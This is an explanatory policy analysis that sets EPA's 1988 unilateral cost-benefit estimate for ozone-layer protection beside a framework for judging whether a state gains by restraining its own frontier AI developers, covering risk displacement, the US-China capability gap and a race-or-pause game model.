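# Does acting alone pay? National cost-benefit calculations for ozone protection and for limits on advanced AI

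## What it means for a policy to pay a country that acts alone

A unilateral cost-benefit calculation compares a policy's costs and benefits to one country's people, assuming no other country adopts it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) that limits on chemicals that thin the ozone layer would bring Americans benefits worth $1,373 billion and cost them $21 billion, in 1985 dollars, even if the rest of the world did nothing. That is about $65 of benefit for each dollar of cost.

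No government appears to have published a comparable figure for artificial intelligence. Many researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and a state might lower that risk by limiting what its own developers build. Unilateral restraint means adopting such a limit without a matching one abroad. Whether it would pay the state that adopts it can be calculated in the same way as for ozone protection, but the estimates are much less certain.

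### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that manufacturers valued for their stability. Refrigerators and air conditioners used them as coolants, aerosol cans used them as propellants, and factories used them to make foam and clean electronics. Halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, went mainly into fire extinguishers.

The same stability makes these chemicals dangerous to ozone. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, and no natural process removes them from the lower atmosphere, so air carries them up to the stratosphere, where most of the planet's ozone lies, within a few years. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). A loose oxygen atom then takes that atom from the chlorine, which can start again. The chemists Mario Molina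 and Sherwood Rowland first outlined this threat in 1974. According to EPA's *Basic Ozone Layer Science*, a single chlorine atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Bromine from halons is even more destructive.

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's UVB, a band of ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer lets more UVB through. EPA reported in 1988 that each 1 percent increase in UVB would raise the number of nonmelanoma skin cancers, which are common and seldom fatal, by about 1 to 3 percent. Melanoma is rarer and much deadlier. Most of the chemicals that deplete ozone stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer and spread around the globe, so one country's emissions harm people everywhere.

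Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty text, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), required each industrialized member to hold its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from about mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Consumption of three halons had to stay at or below the 1986 level from about 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. Members also agreed to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and any member could go further than the treaty required.

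These first limits slowed the build-up of CFCs without stopping it. EPA estimated that just stabilizing the concentration of the two main CFCs would require cutting global emissions by about 85 percent. Governments later agreed to phase out the chemicals, and EPA now expects the ozone layer to heal fully near the middle of this century.

### The AI case

A leading AI state is a country whose developers build models at or near the frontier. In late 2026 the two leading AI states are the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China, home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

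People fear broadly two kinds of catastrophe from AI. In misuse, someone uses an AI system to cause mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. In loss of control, humans can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Either could cross borders, as ozone loss does, so a country that restrains its own developers would still be exposed to what developers elsewhere build. By 1988 scientists could estimate how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy and how many cancers would follow, but nobody has an equivalent estimate of how much harm a given amount of AI development would cause.

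### The terms of the calculation

The baseline is the projected future without the policy, and analysts measure every effect of the policy against it. EPA's baseline for ozone projected that the use of CFCs and halons would grow until 2050 and then level off, and that half or more of the ozone would be gone by the end of the twenty-first century. A worse baseline raises a policy's estimated benefits because there is more harm to avoid. In a unilateral calculation, the baseline must also include a forecast of what other countries will do, which for AI means guessing how fast rival developers will move.

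Willingness to pay is the most money people would give up to avoid a given risk. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay, on average, $100 to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Economists look for these amounts in real behavior, such as what people spend on car safety options or smoke detectors.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together avoid one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $10 million in total for one fewer death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The figure varies a good deal in practice. EPA used $3 million in its ozone analysis, while the US Department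 of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, partly because of inflation. These figures come from choices about small risks, and it is doubtful that they apply to an event that could kill a large part of a population.

The discount rate is the yearly percentage analysts use to convert future costs and benefits to their present value. At a rate r, an amount due in t years has a present value of that amount divided by (1 + r)^t. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives an example. At 7 percent, an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million in 2024 terms if it begins in 2025, and $163 million if it begins in 2027.

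The discount rate hardly matters over a few years, but it can decide the result over decades. A harm of $1,000 billion fifty years from now has a present value of about $372 billion at 2 percent, $228 billion at 3 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent. EPA used 2 percent for ozone, where the costs came early and most of the cancers late. The US government's 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, replaced the older official rates of 3 and 7 percent with a uniform 2 percent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Office of Management and Budget rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. An official who repeated the ozone calculation today would therefore start from higher rates than EPA did.

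### The basic formula

For a single possible catastrophe, the calculation comes down to one line:

net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

Here p₀ is the probability of the harm without the policy, and p₁ is the probability with it. L is the nation's loss if the harm occurs, and C is the policy's cost to the nation. Both are present values and exclude losses and costs to people in other countries.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state faces a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $50 trillion, and that restraint costing $200 billion would lower the chance to 4 percent. The benefit is 1 percent of $50 trillion, or $500 billion, so the state gains $300 billion overall. Now suppose that most of the danger comes from developers abroad, so the same restraint lowers the chance only to 4.9 percent. The benefit shrinks to $50 billion and the state loses $150 billion on the policy, even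 though the catastrophe would be just as bad and the case for preventing it somehow just as strong.

Ozone loss was a gradual harm, so EPA used expected numbers of illnesses and deaths instead of the probability of one event. The same logic applies to both. If a policy lowers the chance of fatal skin cancer by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100 million people, it avoids 1,000 expected deaths. At $3 million per death avoided, the benefit is $3 billion.

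A positive total means that the country gains as a whole, though some people in it may lose. As EPA explains the test, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not any compensation is paid.

### When restraint pays whatever others do

The formula takes the behavior of other states as given. An example with two states, A and B, shows how their choices interact. Each state either restrains its developers or lets them continue. Restraint by either state lowers a danger that both share, a benefit worth 3 to each. The state that restrains its developers also bears a cost. In each cell below, the first number is A's net gain and the second is B's.

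If restraint costs 5, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| A continues | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is better off continuing whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 1 if B restrains itself, and 0 instead of −2 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 0, although joint restraint would give each of them 1. An agreement could produce the better outcome, but each state would have a reason to break it, which game theorists call defecting, so the agreement would need some way to detect and punish cheating.

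If restraint costs only 1, the incentives turn around:

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 2, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by restraining in both columns, getting 5 instead of 3 if B restrains and 2 instead of 0 if B does not. It would therefore restrain even if it were sure that B would not.

The benefits are the same in both tables, and only the cost differs. In this simple model, a state should act alone when the benefit it gets from its own restraint exceeds the cost. If the cost is higher than that benefit but lower than the benefit it gets when both states restrain themselves, it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is higher still, say 7, even joint restraint leaves each state worse off than if neither had acted, so a treaty on those terms is not worth signing. The model assumes that B's choice does not depend on A's. That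 may be wrong for AI, since a rival could speed up when the other side slows down.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States and some other important countries stood to gain from protecting the ozone layer even if they acted alone, so ozone protection was not a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, he thinks it plausible that complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was not worthwhile for the United States even if doing so would have brought every other party into compliance. That would correspond to a cost of 7 in the model. Sunstein bases this judgment on influential estimates from the time but does not endorse any particular set of figures.

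If a country benefits from restraint even when it acts alone, it has no motive to defect. In the second table, a state that abandons joint restraint sees its payoff drop from 5 to 3. Cooperation still helps, because a state that restrains itself alone gets 2 and would get 5 if the other joined. The ozone figures follow the same pattern. EPA estimated the net benefit to Americans at $1,352 billion if the United States acted alone and $3,554 billion under limits much like those of the Montreal Protocol, with an American cost of $21 billion in both cases. The difference came from cuts in other countries, whose emissions would otherwise have kept growing.

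Not all of those countries had the same costs and benefits as the United States. European governments wanted only a freeze on CFCs, and developing countries expected financial help, which the treaty's members later provided through a fund that began with $400 million. Sunstein suggests that many governments were willing to make large cuts only if others did the same. He adds that American producers, especially DuPont, were more eager to develop substitutes when they could expect an international market for them. The ban on imports from non-members gave countries another reason to join if their own costs and benefits were nearly equal.

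## How the EPA calculated the American case on ozone

Executive Order 12291 required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. EPA expected its limits on CFCs and halons to reach that threshold, so it published a full analysis with the final rule in August 1988.

The calculation had six steps. The EPA projected how much of the chemicals the world would use, modeled how much ozone they would destroy, estimated how many Americans would fall ill or die as a result, put a money value on those harms, discounted the total to present value, and worked out what it would cost American industry to use less of the chemicals. Each step used the result of the one before, so an error in the first projection would affect almost every later number.

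### The options

The EPA compared seven policies with a baseline in which no country controlled the chemicals. Four covered only CFCs. One of these was a worldwide freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, and the other three followed that freeze with cuts that eventually reached 20, 50 or 80 percent. A fifth policy combined the 50 percent cut with a freeze on halons, to match the Montreal Protocol as closely as possible. In a sixth, the world followed the Protocol while the United States went further and cut its own CFC use by 80 percent.

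In the remaining option, the United States kept to the Protocol's limits and no other country acted. The EPA included this case "for comparison purposes only" because 37 nations had already signed the treaty, but only this case shows whether the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the costs.

EPA also varied its assumptions about foreign behavior from option to option. For the Protocol, it assumed 94 percent participation among other developed countries and 65 percent among developing ones. It expected CFC use to grow more slowly even in countries that stayed out, because companies would stop investing in new CFC products once regulation looked likely.

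In the US-only case, EPA assumed that foreign use would grow exactly as in the baseline. This meant that no government would follow the American example, no foreign company would adopt American substitutes, and no CFC-using industry would move abroad to escape the rule. Acting alone would have looked better if EPA had counted foreign imitation, and worse if it had counted industry moving abroad.

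### From chemical use to ozone loss

CFC use had grown with the economy, so the EPA tied its baseline to economic growth. It assumed that American use would rise by 3.75 percent a year until 1992 and by 2.5 percent a year from then until 2050. For the Soviet bloc it used 8 percent a year until 1990, the rate the Soviet government had announced during the treaty talks. For China and India it assumed 15 percent a year until 1992 and 10 percent a year from then until 2000. The EPA projected that world use, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, would grow from about 1 billion kilograms in 1986 to more than 7 billion in 2050, and it assumed no growth after that.

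The EPA called projections over such long periods "necessarily speculative", and it had already revised this one. The draft analysis of December 1987 assumed growth of 2.5 percent a year from the start. Trade data then showed that American production of the two main CFCs had risen by 11 and 14 percent between 1986 and 1987.

The United States used enough CFCs to make a difference by acting alone. It accounted for about 20 percent of the world's use of CFC-11, which went mainly into foam, and about 30 percent of CFC-12, the coolant in car air conditioners. It also used nearly 40 percent of the world's CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics.

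EPA then converted use into emissions. An aerosol can releases its CFCs at once, while rigid foam holds them for decades. To turn emissions into ozone loss, EPA used a simplified version of a computer model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center. The model treats the atmosphere as a single vertical column and gives one global average. These are the results for the three most important cases, as percentages of ozone lost:

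| | 2000 | 2025 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1.0 | 4.6 | 15.7 | 50 | 50 |
| United States alone | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 27.4 | 49.0 |
| Montreal Protocol | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

EPA capped the estimated loss at 50 percent because the data behind the simplified version of the model did not extend any further. The model itself predicted larger losses without controls.

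EPA also left out recent evidence of unexpected ozone losses. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey had reported a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, found that global ozone had fallen more than expected over the previous 17 years. EPA judged that scientists did not yet understand these losses well enough to change the model. Its near-term estimates were therefore probably too low.

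The estimates for the late twenty-first century have a different weakness. They assume that other countries would never respond, even as half the ozone layer disappeared. If those countries had eventually acted without the United States, the baseline would have included less damage, and American restraint would have prevented less harm.

### From ozone loss to illness and death

EPA used this formula to estimate how the extra ultraviolet (UV) radiation would affect each type of skin cancer:

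proportional change in cases = (1 + proportional change in UV)^b − 1

The exponent b, the dose-response coefficient, is roughly the percentage increase in cases that follows a 1 percent increase in UV. EPA's middle estimates of b for white men were 2.03 for squamous cell cancer and 1.29 for basal cell cancer, the two main types of nonmelanoma skin cancer. With 10 percent more UV, squamous cell cases would rise by about 21 percent and basal cell cases by about 13 percent. EPA used a similar kind of coefficient for cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, but its value was only 0.225, so the same increase in UV would raise the number of cataracts by about 2 percent.

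EPA applied the coefficients to a projection of the American population by age, sex, race and latitude. It assumed that only white Americans would get additional skin cancers. Among people born before 2075, EPA's baseline projected 178 million extra cases of nonmelanoma skin cancer, 893,000 extra cases of melanoma and 20 million extra cataracts. The extra skin cancers would kill 3.74 million people, in addition to the about 3 million skin cancer deaths EPA expected in the same population if the ozone layer stayed intact.

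Squamous cell cancer accounts for 87 percent of the extra deaths. The EPA assumed that it kills about 3.75 percent of patients, compared with 0.31 percent for basal cell cancer, but acknowledged that it had limited information on these death rates. If the true rate for squamous cell cancer were half as high, the estimate of extra deaths would fall by more than 40 percent.

The Protocol would avoid about 3.65 million of the 3.74 million deaths. The United States acting alone would avoid about 1.2 million.

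### Putting a money value on the harm

EPA valued each death avoided at $3 million and assumed that this value would rise with income per person, by an average of 1.7 percent a year through 2075. That growth nearly cancels the 2 percent discount rate. Counting from 1985, a death avoided in 2075 would be worth about $13.7 million at the time, which has a present value of about $2.3 million. If the value had stayed at $3 million, the present value would be about $500,000. If the value rose but the discount rate were 6 percent, the present value would be about $72,000.

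To value nonfatal skin cancers, EPA asked a group of specialists about the cost of treatment, lost work and prevention. It arrived at averages of $4,000 for a basal cell cancer, $7,000 for a squamous cell cancer and $15,000 for a melanoma. These amounts leave out pain and suffering. For cataracts, EPA used $15,000 per case, from a separate study of what society would pay to avoid them.

The environmental estimates were much cruder. EPA applied a study of how UV affects anchovy larvae to all the main commercial fish and shellfish. It used results for soybeans to estimate the damage to every major grain crop. It scaled up studies of two ports, Charleston and Galveston, to value the effect of rising seas on all the major ports. EPA described its crop and fish figures as "quite speculative".

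These weak estimates have little influence on the total. In the US-only case, avoided deaths make up about 96 percent of the $1,373 billion in benefits. The other benefits come to just under $50 billion, including nearly $29 billion from avoided nonfatal cancers and cataracts. At a 2 percent discount rate, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the policy's cost even if EPA had placed no value on the lives saved.

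### Costing the substitutes

To estimate costs, the EPA divided the uses of CFCs and halons into 74 categories and listed nearly 900 ways to use less of these chemicals. It rejected about 350 as too toxic, impractical or expensive, and narrowed the rest to about 300 that industry could adopt together.

For each measure, EPA calculated a trigger price, the increase in the price of CFCs that would make the measure cheaper than continuing to buy CFCs. It then added up the reductions from each measure, starting with the lowest trigger price, until the total met the legal limit. Makers of foam packaging could quickly switch to HCFC-22, a related chemical that does about 5 percent as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11. Makers of car air conditioners had to wait for a new coolant, FC-134a. EPA expected it to reach the market in 1992 and to become worthwhile once the price of CFC-12 rose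 by $5.48 per kilogram.

EPA counted as costs only the extra labor, equipment, energy and materials that society would need to produce the same goods. When scarcity raises the price of CFCs, buyers pay more to the companies that make them. EPA treated these extra payments as a transfer from one group of Americans to another and excluded them from the cost. It estimated the transfers at $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion through 2000. The economist Stephen DeCanio warned EPA that the resulting profits could tempt CFC producers to delay the substitutes, and recommended a fee to take some of the profit.

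The total cost depended on how fast industry reacted. In the slow scenario, CFC prices more than quadrupled in the first year and the policy cost $39.5 billion through 2075. In the fast scenario, the policy cost $20.8 billion, because companies found enough free or money-saving measures to keep CFC prices from rising until 1993. EPA used the fast scenario in its main table, where the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs. With the slow scenario, they would be about 35 times the costs.

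EPA thought it had probably overestimated long-run costs, since it could not include technologies not yet invented. But it also left out temporary layoffs, administrative costs and any unknown dangers of the substitutes. A two-year delay in the three main substitutes would have added $1.5 billion to the cost of the slow scenario. The treaty's members later phased out the chemicals entirely, so their actual spending was for a stricter policy than the one EPA had analyzed.

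The EPA used the same cost for the United States whether or not other countries joined, because American companies would have to make the same cuts either way. This may understate the cost of acting alone, since substitutes might have arrived later or cost more without the international market that Sunstein mentions.

### The results

The table gives the results for all seven options. The deaths avoided are those among Americans born before 2075, and the money is in billions of 1985 dollars.

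| Option | Ozone loss in 2075 | Deaths avoided | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze | 6.9% | 3.42 million | 3,314 | 7 |
| CFC cut of 20% | 5.6% | 3.49 million | 3,396 | 12 |
| CFC cut of 50% | 4.0% | 3.57 million | 3,488 | 13 |
| CFC cut of 80% | 2.7% | 3.62 million | 3,553 | 22 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 3.65 million | 3,575 | 21 |
| Protocol, with a US cut of 80% | 1.6% | 3.66 million | 3,589 | 24 |
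| United States alone | 27.4% | 1.21 million | 1,373 | 21 |

A worldwide freeze on CFC use alone brings more than 90 percent of the Protocol's benefits at a third of the cost. Most of the danger in the baseline comes from decades of growth in CFC use, which a freeze prevents, so each further cut adds much less benefit.

In the table, unilateral American restraint is worth $1,373 billion if other countries do nothing, but an additional unilateral cut is worth only $14 billion if they are already following the Protocol. The first measure is larger, since it also prevents decades of growth in American use. Even so, the difference shows that the value of one country's restraint can depend heavily on what other countries are doing. The earlier two-state example left this out by giving each state's restraint the same value whatever the other state did.

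The additional American cut might not have been worth its cost. The extra cost is $3 billion in the main table, but EPA's chapter on costs gives higher totals for this option. Those totals imply an extra $11 billion if industry reacts quickly and about $26 billion if it reacts slowly. At $26 billion, the United States would have lost money by going beyond the Protocol on its own.

### Why acting alone passed

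American restraint would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. In the baseline, half the ozone is gone by 2075. If the United States acts alone, the loss is almost as large by 2100, because foreign emissions keep growing and eventually do most of the damage that American emissions would have done.

The delay is still very valuable because it protects people during the decades when the two paths are far apart. In 2075, ozone loss is 27.4 percent instead of 50 percent. Skin cancer risk depends on lifetime exposure, so people who grow up under a thicker ozone layer keep some of the benefit in old age. The deaths avoided by acting alone also tend to come earlier than those avoided by the Protocol, so the EPA discounted them less. Acting alone avoids 33 percent as many deaths as the Protocol but brings 38 percent of its benefits.

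The 50 percent ceiling makes American restraint look less effective in the last decades of the century. By 2100 the two paths are only one percentage point apart, but without the ceiling the baseline would have passed 50 percent and the gap would have been larger. That larger gap matters only if the model is reliable at such extreme losses, which is doubtful. For fish, EPA was more cautious and assumed no further damage once UV had risen by 60 percent, because the experiments had not tested larger increases.

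The 2075 cut-off also affects the result. EPA counted costs through 2075 and benefits to everyone born before then, including illnesses avoided as late as 2165. It reasoned that CFCs stay in the air so long that many of the benefits come well after the costs. If the benefits already exceeded the costs on this basis, counting later years would only strengthen the case.

That is clearly true of the Protocol, which would bring people born between 2075 and 2165 another $680 billion in benefits and avoid about 1.46 million deaths among them. Acting alone would do far less for them, because the delay is almost over by then. It would avoid about 78,000 deaths and bring $53 billion in benefits, against costs of $7 billion to $13 billion over the same period. The benefits would still be between 4 and 8 times the costs.

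### How far the assumptions could change

EPA reran the calculation with different assumptions about CFC growth, foreign participation, other gases that affect ozone, skin cancer rates, the value of a life and the discount rate. The discount rate made the most difference. At 6 percent, avoided cancer deaths under the Protocol were still worth about 12 times the cost.

The harshest combined test for the United States acting alone used a 6 percent discount rate and a value of $2 million per life. The benefits came to $19 billion and the costs to $5 billion, a net gain of about $14 billion. The most generous test used 1 percent and $12 million, and it produced a net gain of $16,841 billion. The net gain is positive in both tests, although it is more than a thousand times larger in the second. The calculation could not provide a precise value for the policy, but a precise value was not needed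 to decide whether the policy was worthwhile.

One objection is that people might spend less time in the sun as UV increased, and doctors might get better at preventing or curing skin cancer. After public comments on its draft, the EPA added tests in which medical progress reduced the number of cases. It concluded that benefits far exceeded costs "under virtually all possible assumptions about ozone depletion and CFC use".

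The size of the margin supports that conclusion. At a 2 percent discount rate, acting alone covers its costs if only 1.5 percent of the estimated benefits are real, or 3 percent if industry reacts slowly. Hats, sunscreen and better medicine would have to eliminate at least 97 percent of the harm to reverse the result, and they would cost money too. In the harshest test, eliminating about three quarters of the harm would be enough to reverse it.

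### The White House estimate of 1987

While governments were still negotiating, Moore (1987) had done a simpler version of the calculation in *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers. He estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would avoid 992,900 deaths among Americans then alive or born through 2075. He put the cost at no more than $13 billion and the ratio of benefits to costs at about 100 to 1, which implies benefits of about $1,300 billion. He called the figure a lower bound because it left out nonfatal illness and environmental damage, though he noted that it assumed no changes in people's behavior.

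A further cut of 30 percent would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore thought this step also appeared justified, though with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs. He pointed out that governments would review the evidence again before taking it.

Moore's total is close to EPA's later figure for the United States acting alone, but Moore was assessing the international controls under negotiation. His ratio of 100 to 1 is evidence that the treaty was a good deal for Americans, though not that they would have gained by acting alone.

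In 1988, fifteen months after Moore's memo, EPA calculated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would avoid 3.49 million deaths, about three and a half times the memo's estimate. For the further 30 percent cut, the two estimates nearly agree, with 78,700 deaths avoided in the memo and about 76,000 in EPA's analysis. This suggests that the baseline had become much worse, while estimates of what happens under controls had hardly changed. EPA had raised its forecast of near-term CFC growth in the meantime, which probably explains part of the increase.

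If EPA's 1988 estimate of the benefit of acting alone was also three and a half times the true figure, the benefit would still be about $390 billion, more than 18 times the cost.

### Counting people who were not yet born

Almost all the people the policy would save had not been born when the EPA did its analysis. Of the 1.2 million deaths avoided if the United States acted alone, only about 21,000 were among people already alive. About 396,000 were among people born between 1986 and 2029, and 788,000 among those born from 2030 to 2074.

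How much these future deaths should count is partly an ethical question. DeCanio (2003) writes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that the administration recognized fairness between generations and the valuation of risk as essential parts of the economic analysis. It adopted a principle of intergenerational neutrality, giving the interests of future people the same weight as those of people alive today. According to DeCanio, any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits then overwhelmingly favored regulation.

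EPA's main calculation nearly followed this principle. The value of a life rose by 1.7 percent a year and EPA discounted at 2 percent, so the present value of a death fell by only about 0.3 percent for each year it lay in the future, at least until 2075. EPA noted that some analysts reject any discounting of human lives, and it also tested a discount rate of zero.

The alternative counts only people alive at the time. The 21,000 deaths avoided among them would be worth at most $64 billion at $3 million each, compared with costs of $21 billion to $40 billion through 2075. Acting alone would probably still have paid, but the avoided deaths would have been worth no more than about three times the cost. The much higher ratio in EPA's main result depends on including Americans who would be born over the following ninety years.

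## Step one: estimating what one state's restraint changes while rivals continue

The EPA's rule set exact limits and dates, so analysts could work out how much less of each chemical Americans would use. Proposals to restrain AI are seldom that specific. A government might pay for safety research, require tests before release, or forbid the training of stronger models, and each would change the danger by a different amount at home and abroad. An analyst needs to know the policy before estimating p₀ − p₁, the amount by which it would lower the probability of catastrophe while rivals continue.

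### Three kinds of restraint

The mildest option is to pay for safety research, which aims to keep AI systems under human control and prevent their misuse. It limits a country's developers only if it draws staff and computing power away from building stronger models. The results can also help people abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that other companies can adopt published safety techniques. But a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, so publishing it could also help rivals advance.

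A state can also set binding safety standards. Amodei proposes that American law require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, accept testing by the government or licensed outside testers, and give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Such standards make a country's own models safer but do not bind foreign developers, whose models may still reach its people.

The strongest option is to slow or stop frontier development. A government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, make them wait before using a new model to build the next one, or ban training runs. This can remove the most danger at home, but it gives rivals the most time to catch up.

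### Displacement

Let r be the fall in the probability that a country's own developers cause a catastrophe. Some of that risk may come back, because foreign developers build the same dangerous system a few months later or speed up when they see a chance to take the lead. Displacement, d, is the share of r that comes back. The fall in total risk is then:

p₀ − p₁ = r(1 − d)

Suppose restraint removes 2 percentage points of risk at home, and let d be the risk displaced abroad for each point removed. If d is 0.25, total risk falls by 1.5 points. If d is 1, total risk does not change, and if d is 1.5, it rises by 1 point. Displacement excludes the risk that foreign developers would have caused anyway, which belongs in the baseline.

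EPA's US-only case effectively set d to zero. This assumption was fairly natural for a pollutant, because lower CFC emissions from American factories gave foreign factories little reason to emit more. AI developers compete to be first and learn from one another, so an analyst has to estimate d.

Displacement is likely to be small if rivals are far behind, depend on the leader's discoveries, or choose to slow down too. It is near one if a close rival soon builds the same system with the same flaws, and can exceed one if the rival is less careful than the country that held back. For safety research, displacement can be negative, because foreign developers who adopt the results become less dangerous.

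The answer also depends on the period an analyst considers. A one-year pause may have little displacement during that year but a great deal over the following ten if it only postpones the same event. The pause lowers the risk permanently only if someone uses the extra time to make later systems safer.

### How far behind China is

*As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the United States and China keep racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. Estimates of the gap between the two countries differ, partly because they measure different things.

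Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Dan Wang puts the lead at 6 to 9 months in *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay in Freedom Frequency, and says the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China.

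The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, performed about as well on three new tests as a model Anthropic had released in June.

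Test scores are harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models perform only about 3 percent worse than American ones. Yet an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did far worse than its American rivals when British and American government institutes assessed its hacking ability in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that one of the tests was whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

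The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

For misuse, the gap for open-weight models matters most. If American rules keep attackers from using an American model to break into computer systems, but an equally capable model is free to download four or five months later, the attackers can switch to that one. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from a published model and that nobody can recall it. The American rules would still give defenders those months to fix their software, but after that, displacement could be close to one.

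### A model of racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a state would gain by halting its work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. They assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI experts, if the winning state raced, and no danger if it paused.

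The payoffs are on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C, whichever of them caused it. If C is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

The chance of winning depends on how far ahead a state is and how uncertain the technology is. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability:

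P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses becomes more likely to win, and the size of this boost is B = 0.15/σ. In the main example, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5. If the states are also equally capable, each has a 50 percent chance of winning when both race or both pause. If only one races, it has an 82 percent chance of winning.

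The appendix gives two thresholds for the frontrunner. It gains by pausing when the rival also pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1

and it gains by pausing while the rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1

For equally capable states, the first threshold is 1.59 and the second is 8.86, so the catastrophe must cost more than five times the first threshold before a state should pause without its rival.

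If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50 percent to 69.5 percent, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent. If the rival races, pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 12.3 percent, because the rival will probably win anyway. Pausing also lowers the state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5 percent to 18.2 percent. That is a loss of about 24 percentage points in exchange for a reduction in catastrophe risk of less than 3, which is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as winning is good.

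These numbers also give a value for displacement. When both states race, each causes half of the 15 percent risk, or 7.5 percentage points. If one state pauses, it removes its own 7.5 points, but the rival's share rises to 12.3 points because the rival wins more often. That 4.8-point increase offsets about 64 percent of the risk the pausing state removed.

If the frontrunner has a large lead and would win 90 percent of the time when both race, displacement falls to about 26 percent and the threshold for pausing alone drops from 8.86 to 0.97. Pausing alone would then be justified even if a catastrophe were only about as bad as a safe win is good.

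The model assumes that both states are equally careless when they race. If the rival were more careless, displacement would be higher. Between equally capable states, displacement would exceed 100 percent if the rival's racing carried a risk above about 24 percent and the pausing state's racing would have carried a risk of 15 percent.

### Four possible outcomes

The model produces one of four situations, depending on the size of the lead and the cost of catastrophe. This table applies the formulas in the appendix to two cases, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

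| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equally capable states | Frontrunner 90% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
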